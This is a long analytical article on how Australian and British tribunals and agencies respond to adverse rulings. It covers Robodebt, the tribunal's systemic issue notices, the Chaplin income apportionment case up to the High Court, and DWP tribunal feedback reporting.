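Kyrou would "like to think" that, under the new Act, the tribunal would have taken steps against Robodebt by March 2017, when Carney ruled against averaging. In Kyrou's scenario, the deputy president in charge of social security cases tells the president about the ruling. The president asks registry staff to find the next case that raises the same legal question, then sends it to the Guidance and Appeals Panel. The department has to attend, the panel issues a guidance decision, and the tribunal publishes it.

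Most of this is plausible. A published ruling in 2017 would have given recipients' lawyers something to cite almost two years before Masterton went to court. The Ombudsman would also have found it hard to rely on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful.

The process is weakest at its first step, when someone senior has to recognise that a ruling matters and decide to act on it. The old tribunal's leaders could have published Carney's ruling without the recipient's name but did not. They could also refer questions of law to the Federal Court, but the tribunal told the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2024 that it had made no such referral in the previous three financial years, partly because the legal requirements were so complex. The new tribunal's powers could also go unused, although the Act now makes the deputy presidents responsible for looking for systemic issues.

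In *Identifying and Notifying Systemic Issues*, Kyrou (2026) describes how he has tried to make this more reliable. The Act does not define a systemic issue. He takes it to mean a problem that affects a number of decisions, harms the people concerned, and comes from an agency repeatedly applying the same policy, practice or reading of the law. A coded error fits that description well. The tribunal finishes more than 65,000 cases a year, far too many for a president to follow, so he has asked all members and staff to report possible issues. Their instructions give examples, such as an agency regularly misapplying the law or failing to follow the tribunal's orders.

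### What happens when the agency concedes

An agency can avoid a ruling by giving the applicant what they asked for. Kyrou raised this objection himself in 2024. He said that if the department had offered to settle, the panel would probably have made a consent order and there would have been no reasoned decision to publish. But the president could already have alerted ministers and asked the Council to investigate.

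A dispute over tax refunds tested that answer 18 months later. Families who receive too much family assistance owe the money back, and the tax office can take it out of their tax refunds through an automated process. The tax office counted about 185,000 of these transactions in 2023–24 and 156,000 in 2024–25.

Under the law, the Commissioner of Taxation "may" use a refund in this way, which leaves room to consider a person's circumstances. The automated process takes no account of them, even when Services Australia has agreed to pause the debt or accept instalments because repayment would cause severe hardship. A parent with such an agreement could still lose a refund that she needed for school or medical bills.

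*Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025* (Kyrou, 2025) describes what happened when people took these cases to the tribunal. The Department of Social Services argued that the tax commissioner had made the decision, and the commissioner argued that no legislation allowed the tribunal to review it. In some cases, the commissioner returned the refund and the applicant withdrew, so the correction applied only to that applicant.

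Accountants Daily's *Taxpayer's fight with the ATO highlights systemic issues with automated offsets* reports that an applicant named McNair got her refund back but continued her case, without a lawyer, so that others would not face the same difficulties. The tribunal dismissed her application because it had no power to review the decision.

Conceding cases did not hide the issue, however, because a member of the tribunal's registry staff noticed that similar applications kept arriving and reported the pattern. Kyrou wrote to the tax commissioner in August 2025 and issued a public notice on 16 September. None of this required anyone at the tribunal to win a legal argument first. That is an important advantage with automated systems, because complaints can reveal that software is treating people alike even when no case reaches a decision.

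The tax office offered little resistance, though. One of its second commissioners replied that the shortcomings were significant and needed urgent attention, and that the office had been working on them since May 2024. The tax office therefore already knew about the problem, but the notice made it public and added pressure. ATO (2025), the tax office's public response the next day, also acknowledged the issue.

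A more determined agency could have challenged the notice. The Act refers to systemic issues "related to the making of reviewable decisions", and both agencies maintained that there was no reviewable decision. Kyrou read the phrase broadly and relied on his other functions as a fallback, and the tax office did not object.

An agency could also concede earlier, during its own internal review, and one that wanted to hide a fault would do best to settle then. The tribunal would never see the case, so its registry staff could not spot a pattern. According to the Administrative Review Council, Services Australia also publishes no figures on how many internal reviews it receives or how they end.

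### What the notices have achieved

After a notice, the minister or agency has three months to tell the Council what it has done or plans to do. Parliament did not set a deadline for fixing the problem. By July 2026, Kyrou had issued two notices. That is a small number for a tribunal of this size, but it is hard to interpret because he writes to the agency before issuing a notice, and some problems may be resolved at that stage.

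The Council decided in November 2025 to investigate the tax refunds. It was still working on its recommendations eight months later, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026). By then the government had introduced a bill to deal with parts of the problem. This is much more than the Robodebt rulings led to in the same time, although the notice was not the only cause.

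The other notice concerned how an agency responded to losing a case. In its FTXB ruling, the old tribunal had rejected the Department of Social Services' interpretation of the law on income apportionment, though the High Court eventually upheld that interpretation. While an appeal was pending, the department paused most affected cases but applied its own interpretation for people who asked for a decision. In *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024*, Kyrou (2024) asked the Council whether an agency may do this. He acknowledged that the department had acted in good faith and kept the tribunal informed, which sets the episode apart from Robodebt.

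The Administrative Review Council decided against an inquiry and chose to write general guidance instead (*Meeting of ARC 19 May 2025*, 2025). That guidance is its *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026). An agency that disagrees with a ruling on the law may appeal, ask for the ruling to be suspended (a stay), or pause other affected cases during an appeal. If it does none of these, the Council expects it to apply the ruling to everyone.

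By that standard, the Robodebt department was plainly in the wrong, because it neither pursued its appeals nor paused the scheme in response to the rulings.

The Council's guidance took 18 months. At that pace, a tribunal notice about averaging in March 2017 would have led to guidance in September 2018, 14 months before the department stopped raising debts by averaging alone. The notice itself would have been public from the start, and recipients' lawyers would probably have made better use of it than the department.

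The Guidance and Appeals Panel has also started slowly. Up to June 2025, the president had referred 18 cases to it, and it had made one substantive decision. The Administrative Review Tribunal describes that decision as a ruling on when the tribunal should send a case back to the original decision-maker. The case arose from a dispute with the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, and did not concern welfare payments.

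### How four agencies learn from their losses

All these mechanisms depend on the tribunal. An agency could find the fault sooner by comparing its own lost cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tried to establish how well agencies do this, in a study of Services Australia, the Department of Home Affairs, the National Disability Insurance Agency and Comcare, which runs the federal workers' compensation scheme. These four agencies accounted for 96 per cent of new tribunal cases in the 11 months to May 2024. Investigators examined procedures and reports from each agency and held 14 interviews with staff.

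The researchers did not interview people who had appealed or check whether decisions became more accurate after an agency lost an appeal. Their findings therefore concern the agencies' arrangements for learning from appeals. People, rather than automated systems, made many of the decisions.

None of the four agencies had publicly committed to learning from tribunal cases. Comcare and the disability agency had internal strategies that covered the whole organisation, while the other two relied on the habits of particular teams. All four were better at studying rulings than settlements. At the disability agency, where about three-quarters of disputes over support plans settle, some people had come to believe that they could get certain kinds of support only by appealing. Staff draw up those plans, but an automated system could easily create the same impression if its operators conceded whenever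 someone reached the tribunal.

The Ombudsman's figure, that up to 81 per cent of second reviews of Centrelink decisions end in a settlement, looks too high. Figures compiled by the Administrative Review Council show that 81 per cent of social security second reviews in 2022–23 ended without a tribunal decision, but that includes reviews the applicant withdrew. Only about half ended in a settlement.

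Half is still a lot of cases to leave unexamined. Services Australia told the investigators that cases often settle because applicants get a fuller explanation, legal advice or better evidence. The Ombudsman could not confirm this because the agency did not keep detailed records of why cases settled. Without those records, the agency cannot tell whether a series of settlements resulted from missing payslips or faulty calculations.

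According to the Administrative Review Council, the tribunal changed 1,770 social security payment decisions at first review in 2021–22, and the department asked for second review 28 times. In 2023–24, the tribunal changed 2,333 decisions and the department asked for second review 69 times. Many of the losses must have depended on one person's facts and deserved no appeal. Even so, the department carried out the great majority of adverse rulings without contesting them, so what else it did with those rulings matters a great deal.

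In 2021, after Robodebt, Services Australia set up a central process for rulings on compliance reviews, the checks that can lead to a debt. Before this, nobody had an overall view of how the agency was carrying out these rulings. Staff now analyse each ruling for wider implications, write instructions for the team that carries it out, and check the result. They also look for trends and report emerging problems to executives, and the business areas involved meet every fortnight.

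The Commonwealth Ombudsman regarded this as a positive step but wanted evidence that both it and the agency's discussions of significant cases changed decisions in practice. Minutes and monthly reports cannot provide that evidence. A better record would list each adverse ruling with the resulting change to guidance or code, or the reason for making no change.

### Comcare's falling caseload

Comcare is the strongest example in the study. After each ruling, its lawyers meet the staff concerned to discuss what the ruling means for that case and others. They consider whether the scheme's policies need to change and enter any lessons in a register that goes to the litigation and policy teams. Claims staff also get advice from lawyers before making a decision, so what the lawyers learn can directly inform new decisions.

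Comcare's open tribunal cases fell from 805 at the end of 2019 to 397 in June 2023. Comcare attributes the fall to its litigation strategy, which it introduced because disputes had become numerous and expensive. Under the strategy, Comcare set targets for finishing cases within 12 months and for the proportion of litigation that ended successfully, and raised them each year.

A smaller caseload is good for injured workers who would otherwise wait, but it does not show that Comcare made better decisions. The number of open cases falls when an agency settles faster or clears old disputes, even if it keeps making the same mistakes. About 75 per cent of Comcare's tribunal cases settle, but Comcare did not analyse why in its otherwise thorough reports. A target for successful litigation can also encourage staff to defend poor decisions or settle the cases they expect to lose. The Commonwealth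 Ombudsman warned agencies in general that staff may manipulate a measure once it becomes a target.

People make Comcare's claims decisions, and its small size and single field of work made change easier. An agency with an automated system could copy the meeting after each ruling, but someone who can change the software would need to attend, because advice to claims staff would not correct a calculation the software performs.

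### Paying for a test case

The tax office's test case programme deals with the problem of concessions more directly than anything Comcare does. It funds taxpayers' litigation to obtain precedents that the office can apply more widely. A taxpayer can apply if the dispute involves an uncertain point of tax law, matters to a section of the public or an industry, and is in the public interest to litigate. The office pays reasonable legal costs, sometimes including costs from before the case began, and keeps a public register of the cases.

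With funding, the taxpayer no longer has to risk thousands of dollars to resolve a question that mainly matters to other people. The tax office would also find it awkward to avoid a ruling by settling with the taxpayer, because it has publicly said it wants an answer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggested that other agencies consider similar dedicated funding.

But the agency still chooses which questions to put to a court. The tax office had been running its programme for almost 30 years when it argued that the tribunal could not review the automated use of tax refunds.

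### The Royal Commission's recommendations since 2023

The government has acted on the Royal Commission's recommendations about the tribunal. The 2024 Act requires publication of significant decisions (recommendation 20.4) and restored the Council (20.5). Recommendations 20.1 to 20.3 concerned how the two departments handle tribunal cases, and most of the evidence of action on these comes from the departments themselves. In November 2024, the Department of Social Services told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that its secretary and other executives now met its lawyers every month to discuss tribunal outcomes. Services Australia promised a six-month trial, starting in early 2025, to record why cases settled or applicants withdrew.

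The Council's inquiry into social security review should provide a more independent view. The Council is considering whether to keep two levels of review, whether the department's absence from first review causes problems, and whether social security cases can reach the Guidance and Appeals Panel easily enough. A 2019 review by the former High Court judge Ian Callinan included the argument against two levels that a second chance may make both the department and the first tribunal member less careful. National Legal Aid's *Administrative Review Council* (2025), a submission to the inquiry, strongly supports keeping both levels. The Administrative Review Council's *Social Security Inquiry* page listed the final report for 30 June 2026, but the Council was still finalising it a month later.

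The government has moved more slowly on automation itself. The Royal Commission asked it to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions (17.1) and a body to monitor and audit them (17.2). In February 2026, the Attorney-General's Department was still reviewing the use of automated decision-making, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 13 February 2026* (2026). Unlike the tribunal, which has to wait for people to apply, an auditor could test a system's decisions before anyone appealed.

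## Income apportionment, a ruling contested up to the High Court

Robodebt's operators neither accepted nor challenged the tribunal's rulings. In a later dispute over income apportionment, the Department of Social Services argued openly that the tribunal had misread the law, and in June 2026 the High Court agreed.

Apportionment is older than Robodebt and affected more people. According to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, it ran from the early 1990s to 2020, the median affected debt was A$330, and the average debt was 19 years old. Rudge and O'Donovan (2026), in *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts*, trace its use in the department's software to 2003. They cite the department's estimate that apportionment affected up to 1.7 million people between then and December 2020, with debts of about A$2.9 billion.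 An official decided to raise the debt in the High Court case, but the dispute was about a formula, and the court's answer applies equally when software applies it.

### One payslip, two fortnights

Matthew Chaplin received youth allowance in 2014–15 while working casual shifts at a grocery store. His employer paid him each Thursday for the previous Monday-to-Sunday week, and his payslips gave his total hours but not the days he worked. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) uses one of these payslips to show why it was difficult to assign his earnings to a benefit fortnight. He earned A$473.55 for the week from 4 to 10 August 2014, but one fortnight ended on Wednesday 6 August and the next began the following day, so the payslip did not show how much he earned in each.

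The law at the time counted income in the fortnight in which it was "first earned, derived or received". Chaplin earned his wages on the days he worked, but nobody could establish which days those were. Apportionment treated his wages as if he had earned the same amount every day. A seventh of A$473.55 is A$67.65, so the method would put three days' worth (A$202.95) in the first fortnight and four days' worth (A$270.60) in the second. If he had worked only at the weekend, the full A$473.55 belonged in the second fortnight.

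Income averaging, the Robodebt method, spread an income total from the tax office over fortnights in which the person might not have worked. Apportionment started from a payslip, so it could misplace earnings only among the fortnights that overlapped the payslip's pay period. Chaplin (2025) made the same distinction in *Appellant's submissions* and told the High Court that his debt was not a Robodebt debt.

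Moving income between fortnights could help or harm the recipient. Suppose again that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Someone who earned the whole A$473.55 at the weekend, and nothing else, should lose A$187 of benefit. Apportionment would reduce the loss to A$137 because it would apply the A$100 allowance twice. But someone who earned the whole amount by Wednesday, in a fortnight when other wages had already reduced the benefit to nothing, should lose no more benefit. If that person earned nothing in the next fortnight, apportionment would wrongly reduce that fortnight's benefit by A$85 because it would count part of the A$473.55 as income for that fortnight.

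The errors therefore partly cancelled out. Rudge and O'Donovan report that when Services Australia recalculated a sample of affected debts using the method the department now prefers, their total value fell by about 7 per cent.

### Two separate legal questions

In 2023 the government conceded that apportionment had been unlawful from at least September 2003 until 7 December 2020. A provision added in 2003 allowed the department to spread income over the days within a single benefit fortnight, but the department also spread it across several fortnights.

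The other question is how to recalculate the old debts. The department proposed to count income in the fortnight the person received it, if the evidence did not show when they had earned it. The High Court approved this "receipt method". The department's victory therefore did not make the old practice lawful, and the department had not asked the court to rule that it was.

Parliament ended this kind of apportionment by changing the income test, with effect from 7 December 2020. The new test counts employment income when the person receives it and spreads it evenly over the days of the pay period, so the law now requires something close to the old method. The change did not resolve the earlier debts. Services Australia stopped raising and reviewing them in July 2021, but the two agencies did not tell the Commonwealth Ombudsman about the problem until February 2023.

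The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated twice. In August 2023, *Ombudsman's Investigation* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2023) announced the first finding, that the agencies had misinterpreted the Act and applied it unlawfully from at least 2003. According to *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023), the Solicitor-General had advised the agencies to find out first whether the lawyers who had given advice could agree on a clear legal position. The second investigation, reported in *Accountability in Action* (Anderson, 2023), dealt with the affected debts. The department took the two reports to mean that it should settle its legal position and restart work promptly. In April 2024, Services Australia resumed a limited number of reviews and new debts, using the receipt method.

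### Two tribunal rulings, both wrong

Chaplin had reported his take-home pay instead of his pay before tax. Tax office data revealed the error in 2019, and an official used apportionment to calculate a debt of A$911.98. Chaplin applied to the tribunal in May 2023, and it accepted that he had made an honest mistake.

In the first-review decision of 8 January 2024, the member held that apportionment was a lawful way of finding facts and rejected the receipt method, although the government had conceded five months earlier that apportionment was unlawful. The department asked for second review within a month. Because many other cases raised the same question, the department, Chaplin and the tribunal agreed to treat his as a test case. Volunteer lawyers helped Chaplin, and Kyrou, then president of the old tribunal, heard the case with two senior members. The department recalculated the debt by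 the receipt method and now claimed A$806.16.

The panel published its decision on 28 August 2024 under the name FTXB, a pseudonym for Chaplin. It rejected both sides' readings of the law and expressly held that the Act did not permit the department's. In its view, Chaplin earned each week's wages on the Sunday, when he became legally entitled to them. It still arrived at the same debt as the department, A$806.16, because whenever one of his work weeks fell across two benefit fortnights, the Sunday and the following payday were in the same fortnight.

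They would not have done so for everyone. If a timesheet had shown that Chaplin worked only from Monday to Wednesday in that August week, both he and the department would have counted the pay in the first fortnight, but the tribunal's reading would still have put it in the second. Neither side defended that reading on appeal, and all three Federal Court judges rejected it.

An agency that had to apply every lost appeal to everyone would have gone back to an unlawful method in January 2024. In August it would have switched to a second wrong method, which a court would have overturned 11 months later. Each switch would have meant reprogramming the calculation and reopening old debts, with up to 1.7 million people affected. A duty to follow every adverse ruling is therefore too strict, but an agency that disagrees with a ruling still needs a fair way to find out who is right.

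### The meaning of "first earned, derived or received"

The four methods treat the August payslip as follows.

| Method | Counted in fortnight ending 6 August | Counted in fortnight starting 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Apportionment, used until December 2020 | A$202.95 | A$270.60 |
| The tribunal's reading in FTXB | Nothing | A$473.55, because the working week ended on Sunday 10 August |
| The department's reading | Nothing | A$473.55, because Chaplin received it on Thursday 14 August |
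| Chaplin's reading | Nothing | Nothing, because nobody can show when he earned it |

Chaplin argued that the law counts income only in the fortnight in which a person earned it, so the department could not use income to establish a debt if it could not identify that fortnight. He denied that this meant ignoring income. The department had powers to collect the evidence at the time, and in his view it should bear the consequences of not having used them.

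The Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia ruled for the department by two to one on 15 July 2025 in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2025). Justices Thawley and Hespe relied on the Act's general instruction to work out a person's income for each fortnight, applying the more specific rules "where appropriate". They held that without evidence of when Chaplin had earned the money, nobody could apply the "first earned" rule, so the general instruction applied instead and the department could use the date of receipt. They did not think Parliament had intended officials to leave out income they knew the person had received.

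Justice Kennett dissented. A social security debt arises from the Act itself, whether or not an official has noticed it, so he reasoned that there must be a "single correct answer" to how much someone was entitled to in a given fortnight, and that it cannot change because an employer has thrown away a timesheet. He wrote that on the department's reading, the available evidence affected the content of the test as well as its result. He added that a person claiming a benefit has to persuade the department of their entitlement, but a department demanding repayment must itself be persuaded, on evidence, that it paid too much. In his view, the department should not ask for the money if it could not prove the debt in court.

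All five High Court judges ruled for the department on 17 June 2026, using more direct reasoning than the Full Court majority. They read the "first earned, derived or received" rule as requiring the person doing the calculation to count income in the earliest fortnight in which the available material shows that the recipient earned, derived or received it. If the material shows only a payment on 14 August, that is the date to use.

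This answers much of Kennett's argument. The Act sets out how an official is to carry out a calculation, and several of the steps already depend on the official's opinion. It also directs the department to deliver services promptly and cheaply, which would be difficult if every payslip required an investigation. The judges accepted that only a court can conclusively determine the correct rate, and that it would do so on the evidence before it.

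Kennett's practical worry remains, because employers have to keep wage records for seven years and the average affected debt was 19 years old, so in most cases the days worked probably can't be established. In February 2024, about nine years after Chaplin's shifts, the department first ordered his employer to produce records of the days he worked, but the employer no longer had them. The Department of Social Services replied in its *First Respondent's submissions* (2026) that nobody knew when the records had disappeared and that Chaplin had waited three years before going to the tribunal. In 2016, Parliament removed a six-year limit on recovering such debts. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended restoring it, and Legal Aid NSW repeated the call after the High Court ruling, according to Australasian Lawyer's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*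 (2026).

### The department's public refusal

Chaplin appealed against FTXB on 24 September 2024. The tribunal had upheld the Department of Social Services' figure, so the department had little to appeal against. On 15 October it filed a notice of contention, which asks a court to uphold a decision for different reasons. Eight days later, its secretary, Ray Griggs, said in a public statement that he remained confident in the department's reading of the law. Services Australia would stop most reviews and new debts until the court ruled, he said, but people with compelling personal reasons could still ask for a decision. The agency would apply the department's reading, tell them about the appeal and warn them that their debt might change.

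The department accepted the result in Chaplin's case but would not apply the tribunal's reasoning to other people who asked, which was a form of non-acquiescence. Robodebt's operators had done much the same without saying so. The department's openness helped claimants and their advisers, who now knew what it thought the law was, which ruling contradicted that view and when a court would consider the question. Legal Aid NSW was able to intervene in the case.

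The courts did not settle the question much faster than they had for Robodebt. The High Court ruled 29 months after the first-review decision in Chaplin's case, while 32 months passed between Carney's March 2017 ruling and the orders in Amato's case. The main advantage was that most people with apportionment debts did not face new demands while they waited, whereas Robodebt continued to raise averaged debts for most of those 32 months.

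Even so, the department had announced that it would not follow a ruling that no court had yet overturned. Rudge and O'Donovan point out that a tribunal's reading of a statute, unlike a court's, does not bind the government. But Margaret Allars, who chairs the Administrative Review Council, thinks the public expects agencies to apply a tribunal's interpretation in future cases too. The Council accepts that an agency may pause cases during an appeal, so the department met the Council's standard for the people whose cases it paused, but arguably not for those who asked for a decision.

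There is some legal uncertainty about this. In his notice about the case, Kyrou observed that the tribunal had stayed the first-review decision in March 2024, which might have affected whether FTXB was also on hold, but that a stay ordinarily suspends a decision, not the reasons for it. He had presided over FTXB, so he was asking the Council whether an agency should have followed his own panel. To avoid a conflict of interest, Kyrou leaves the room when the Council discusses his notices.

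The High Court's later agreement with the department does not fully justify its policy, because the most authoritative ruling available in October 2024 was against the department. When people asked for their debts to be calculated, it would have been fairer to use both methods and claim only the lower amount until the court ruled. The department would have lost little, because it could have corrected the figure later, and people with an urgent reason to ask would not have been worse off for asking.

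It is more troubling that Chaplin had to bring the appeal. Griggs gave the appeal, not the tribunal's ruling, as his reason for the pause. If Chaplin had accepted the decision, the department would have had no court case in which to file its notice. It could have found another case to contest, or kept using a method the tribunal had rejected, with no court considering the question. The second course would have been close to what happened in Robodebt, except that the ruling was public.

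Chaplin had only A$806.16 at stake, and few people would go to the High Court over that sum at their own expense. Victoria Legal Aid represented him there, and each side paid its own costs. The Federal Court had ordered the department to pay his costs even though he lost. An agency that wants a test case should promise at the start to pay the claimant's costs even if the claimant loses, as the tax office's programme does, so that the claimant can appeal without risking a large bill.

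The Administrative Review Council published its guidance six days after the High Court ruled, too late to influence any of this. While preparing the guidance, the Council also considered a tax dispute, according to its *ARC Statement of Position*. The Commissioner of Taxation had lost that dispute in the Federal Court and appealed to the High Court himself.

### Parliament makes the old calculations valid

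Parliament passed a law on 26 November 2025, 20 days after the High Court agreed to hear Chaplin's appeal, and it took effect on 5 December. The law retrospectively makes past apportionment valid and sets out how the department must treat the old income in any new calculation. According to the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), it does not validate Robodebt's income averaging.

The department told the High Court that even if Chaplin won and his case went back to the tribunal, the new law would govern the result. Rudge and O'Donovan disagreed, arguing that if the court accepted Chaplin's whole argument, the tribunal would have to reduce his debt to zero, although the department could then try to raise a new one. Either way, the government had limited what it could lose while the case was still pending, which makes the case a weaker example of an agency submitting to a court's judgment.

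Parliament changed the law to fit the calculations behind the old debts and offered the people affected a fixed payment, rather than ordering a system-wide correction. A practical argument for this was that recalculating debts from 2006 would have meant looking for payslips that many people no longer had, often to change the debt by a small amount. Chaplin's debt, for example, fell by A$105.82.

The payments, of between A$200 and A$600, come from the Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme. The scheme covers debts raised before 5 December 2025, and the A$600 maximum applies to each eligible debt, according to Lye (2026), a statement by Griggs's successor. People have to apply, and the Australian Government's *Legislative Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) puts the cost to individuals of applying and dealing with the scheme at A$51.3 million over ten years.

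Rudge and O'Donovan consider the payments inadequate for most debts because they are based on average errors and capped regardless of the size of the debt. The available figures do not show that the payments are inadequate for the typical debt. Even the minimum payment is more than half the median debt, and the sampled debts fell by only 7 per cent in total when Services Australia recalculated them. The cap could be unfair to people with very large debts. Rudge and O'Donovan also warned that if the High Court rejected the receipt method, the government would have used one unlawful method to set compensation for another, but the judgment removed that problem.

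Rudge and O'Donovan's concern about criminal convictions is harder to answer. Prosecutors have confirmed that apportionment affected the debts of 159 people they prosecuted between May 2018 and May 2023, and that count leaves out the previous 15 years. A lawful calculation might have produced a smaller debt, and so a lighter sentence or no charge. The 2025 law has no procedure for reviewing these convictions. Anyone who accepts a payment must release the Commonwealth from all liability. Rudge and O'Donovan fear this release could prevent a later criminal appeal.

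## How British benefit tribunals report errors back to the department

Few British benefit disputes get as far as Chaplin's did. The former Upper Tribunal judge Stephen Pacey notes in *Judging the Judge* (2015) that only about 1 to 2 per cent of First-tier Tribunal cases go on to the Upper Tribunal, whose rulings bind the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). In the rest, the DWP can learn from a loss only if it finds out why it lost.

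Since 2000, the department has had four ways of learning about the errors tribunals find: an annual report by a senior judge, a list of standard reasons, short written reasons, and its own staff at the hearing. Nearly all the evidence about these methods concerns decisions that officials made about sickness and disability benefits. It is still relevant to automated decisions because the same tribunal hears appeals against them and sends the department the same kind of notice.

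### The presidents' annual reports

The *Social Security Act 1998* required the president of the appeal tribunals to report every year on the standard of the department's decisions, based on the cases that came before the tribunals, and required the Secretary of State to publish the report. Under the amended Act, the duty to report passed in 2008 to the Senior President of Tribunals, who leads the tribunal judges.

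In November 2014 the government asked the House of Lords to abolish the report. Hansard's *Deregulation Bill* (2014) records the debate. Lord Wallace of Tankerness, for the government, said that judges now regularly reported problems to the department through a drop-down list, and that the Senior President saw little practical value in the report. Abolition would free £20,000 worth of judges' time. Lord Kennedy of Southwark, for the opposition, thought the report had become an embarrassment to ministers. He cited Judge Robert Martin, the president of the chamber that hears benefit appeals, who had told a Commons committee that the same errors came back year after year and nobody in the department seemed to take notice.

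Both sides may have been right. If the department ignored the reports, they had little practical value, but abolishing them also removed the public evidence that it was ignoring them. Saving money was a poor reason to abolish them either way. Thomas's figures give an average cost of £227 per appeal, so the report would have paid for itself by preventing about 90 appeals a year.

Parliament passed the repeal in 2015. The explanatory notes to the *Deregulation Act 2015* say that "more direct methods" of feedback had made the report unnecessary. The Senior President could still lay representations before Parliament about matters of importance to the tribunals, but Lord Wallace described that power as a way to bypass a department that was routinely ignoring complaints. The 1998 Act, as it stood in 2008, also required the department to report to Parliament on the standard of its own decisions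 (under the heading *Reports by Secretary of State*), but a department's assessment of itself does not replace a judge's.

The government was removing other outside checks at the same time. In 2010 it closed an independent committee on the department's decision-making standards, and in 2013 it closed the council that had taken over that work. The Social Security Advisory Committee's *Decision Making and Mandatory Reconsideration* (2016) describes both closures. The Advisory Committee advises the government on benefits but cannot make the department act.

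### The 2012 pilot

The drop-down list began as a pilot on 9 July 2012, under an agreement between Judge Martin and the Secretary of State. A judge who allowed an appeal could choose one "primary reason" from the list. The reason then appeared in the decision notice, which went to the claimant and the department.

*Social Security and Child Support Tribunal hearings* (2012), published by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), covers all 28,111 appeals that the tribunal allowed at hearings in Great Britain between 9 July and 31 October 2012. Almost four in five concerned Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), a benefit for people whose health limits their ability to work. Most of the rest concerned Disability Living Allowance.

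| Judge's primary reason | Appeals | Share of all allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Cogent oral evidence, unspecified | 1,237 | 4.4% |
| Cogent oral evidence on physical factors | 4,051 | 14.4% |
| Cogent oral evidence on mental factors | 4,351 | 15.5% |
| Cogent oral evidence on both | 1,736 | 6.2% |
| *All oral evidence* | *11,375* | *40.5%* |
| Different conclusion on substantially the same facts, unspecified | 1,635 | 5.8% |
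| Different conclusion, physical factors | 894 | 3.2% |
| Different conclusion, mental factors | 953 | 3.4% |
| Different conclusion, both | 757 | 2.7% |
| *All different conclusions* | *4,239* | *15.1%* |
| New documentary evidence, unspecified | 571 | 2.0% |
| New documentary evidence from a consultant | 619 | 2.2% |
| New documentary evidence from a GP | 770 | 2.7% |
| New documentary evidence from a health care practitioner | 313 | 1.1% |
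| *All new documentary evidence* | *2,273* | *8.1%* |
| Decision maker misapplied the law | 86 | 0.3% |
| Medical or functional assessment report contained a significant error | 97 | 0.3% |
| No reason given | 10,041 | 35.7% |

Judges gave no reason in more than a third of the cases. They did not have to use the list, and the department thought some might not have heard of it yet. If judges tended to skip the list when none of its options fit the case, the shares for the listed reasons are misleading, but the data cannot show whether this happened.

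The department appeared to do well, because judges attributed only 183 of its 28,111 losses to a mistake of law or a faulty assessment report. The department treated only these two categories as signs of individual error or poor training and guidance, and it promised to investigate them. It attributed most of the other losses to a difference in method, since its officials worked mainly from documents and a tribunal could question the claimant in person.

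The department also compiled the figures as background for an official review of the test that decides who is fit for work, and for a court case alleging that the test failed people with mental health problems. In the ESA cases, judges chose oral evidence about mental factors 3,922 times and oral evidence about physical factors 3,041 times. The test may have been worse at detecting mental illness than physical illness, or more of the people who appealed may have been mentally ill. To find out, the department would have had to compare the appeals with all the claims it had decided, and the publication does not do that.

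### What "cogent oral evidence" can mean

Suppose an official refuses ESA to a woman with severe depression. At the hearing she explains that she has not left home alone for four months. The judge believes her, allows the appeal and chooses "cogent oral evidence on mental factors" as the reason.

The judge would choose the same reason whether or not the first decision was poor. The assessor may never have asked whether the claimant went out. Or she may have told the assessor, who left it out of the report, or written it on her claim form, where the official did not believe it. In any of these cases the first decision was poor, and the department would need to change the assessor's questions, the checks on reports or the way officials weigh a claimant's own account. But if the assessor did ask, and she was too ashamed to answer truthfully, the official made a reasonable decision on the evidence,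 and the truth came out only at the hearing.

Judges could also choose only one reason. If the woman's evidence showed that the assessment report was wrong, the judge had to give either the evidence or the report as the reason. The 97 cases of faulty reports are therefore probably an undercount. Respondents to the Advisory Committee's consultation described many reports that had missed important aspects of a claimant's condition. In those cases, they said, tribunals awarded substantially more points than the report had recommended.

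Ministers interpreted the oral evidence category in the way that suited them. In July 2013, the minister for disabled people, Esther McVey, told MPs that decisions were mostly overturned because new information came up at the appeal, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2013). When a member of the public asked for her source, DWP's *Freedom of Information request 3183/2013* (2013) cited the pilot and added that oral evidence "could include new evidence". However, the judges had not recorded how often it did. Documents, the only evidence that was certainly new, accounted for 8 per cent of the allowed appeals. Even if all the oral evidence was also new, the two categories together account for 49 per cent, and they form a majority only when the appeals for which judges gave no reason are excluded.

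The Advisory Committee left out the cases with no recorded reason and arrived at 63 per cent for oral evidence, 23 per cent for a different conclusion on the same facts, 13 per cent for new documents and 1 per cent for mistakes of law or faulty reports. It warned that the missing reasons could bias the results and that allowing only one reason per case could obscure them. It drew a more useful lesson than McVey had by asking whether the department could get such important oral evidence from claimants earlier, without an expensive hearing. It suggested that officials study how tribunals question people and use the findings to train staff for telephone calls and redesign the claim forms.

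In 2019 the department began contacting claimants for more evidence during mandatory reconsideration, the internal review that people must normally go through before they can appeal. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council, reports that between January and December 2019 the share of reviews that changed the award rose from 23 to 40 per cent for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit for people of working age, and from 23 to 51 per cent for ESA fitness-for-work decisions. This suggests that officials could have obtained much of this evidence earlier by asking for it.

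The figures do not show that feedback from tribunals prompted the new approach. Many wrong decisions still reached the tribunals, where 75 per cent of PIP and ESA appeals succeeded in 2020/21.

### Summary reasons

After the list, judges began to write a few lines of explanation in ESA cases. The tribunal tried this at four hearing venues for eight weeks from 10 June 2013. The department told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that its decision makers were getting better feedback as a result.

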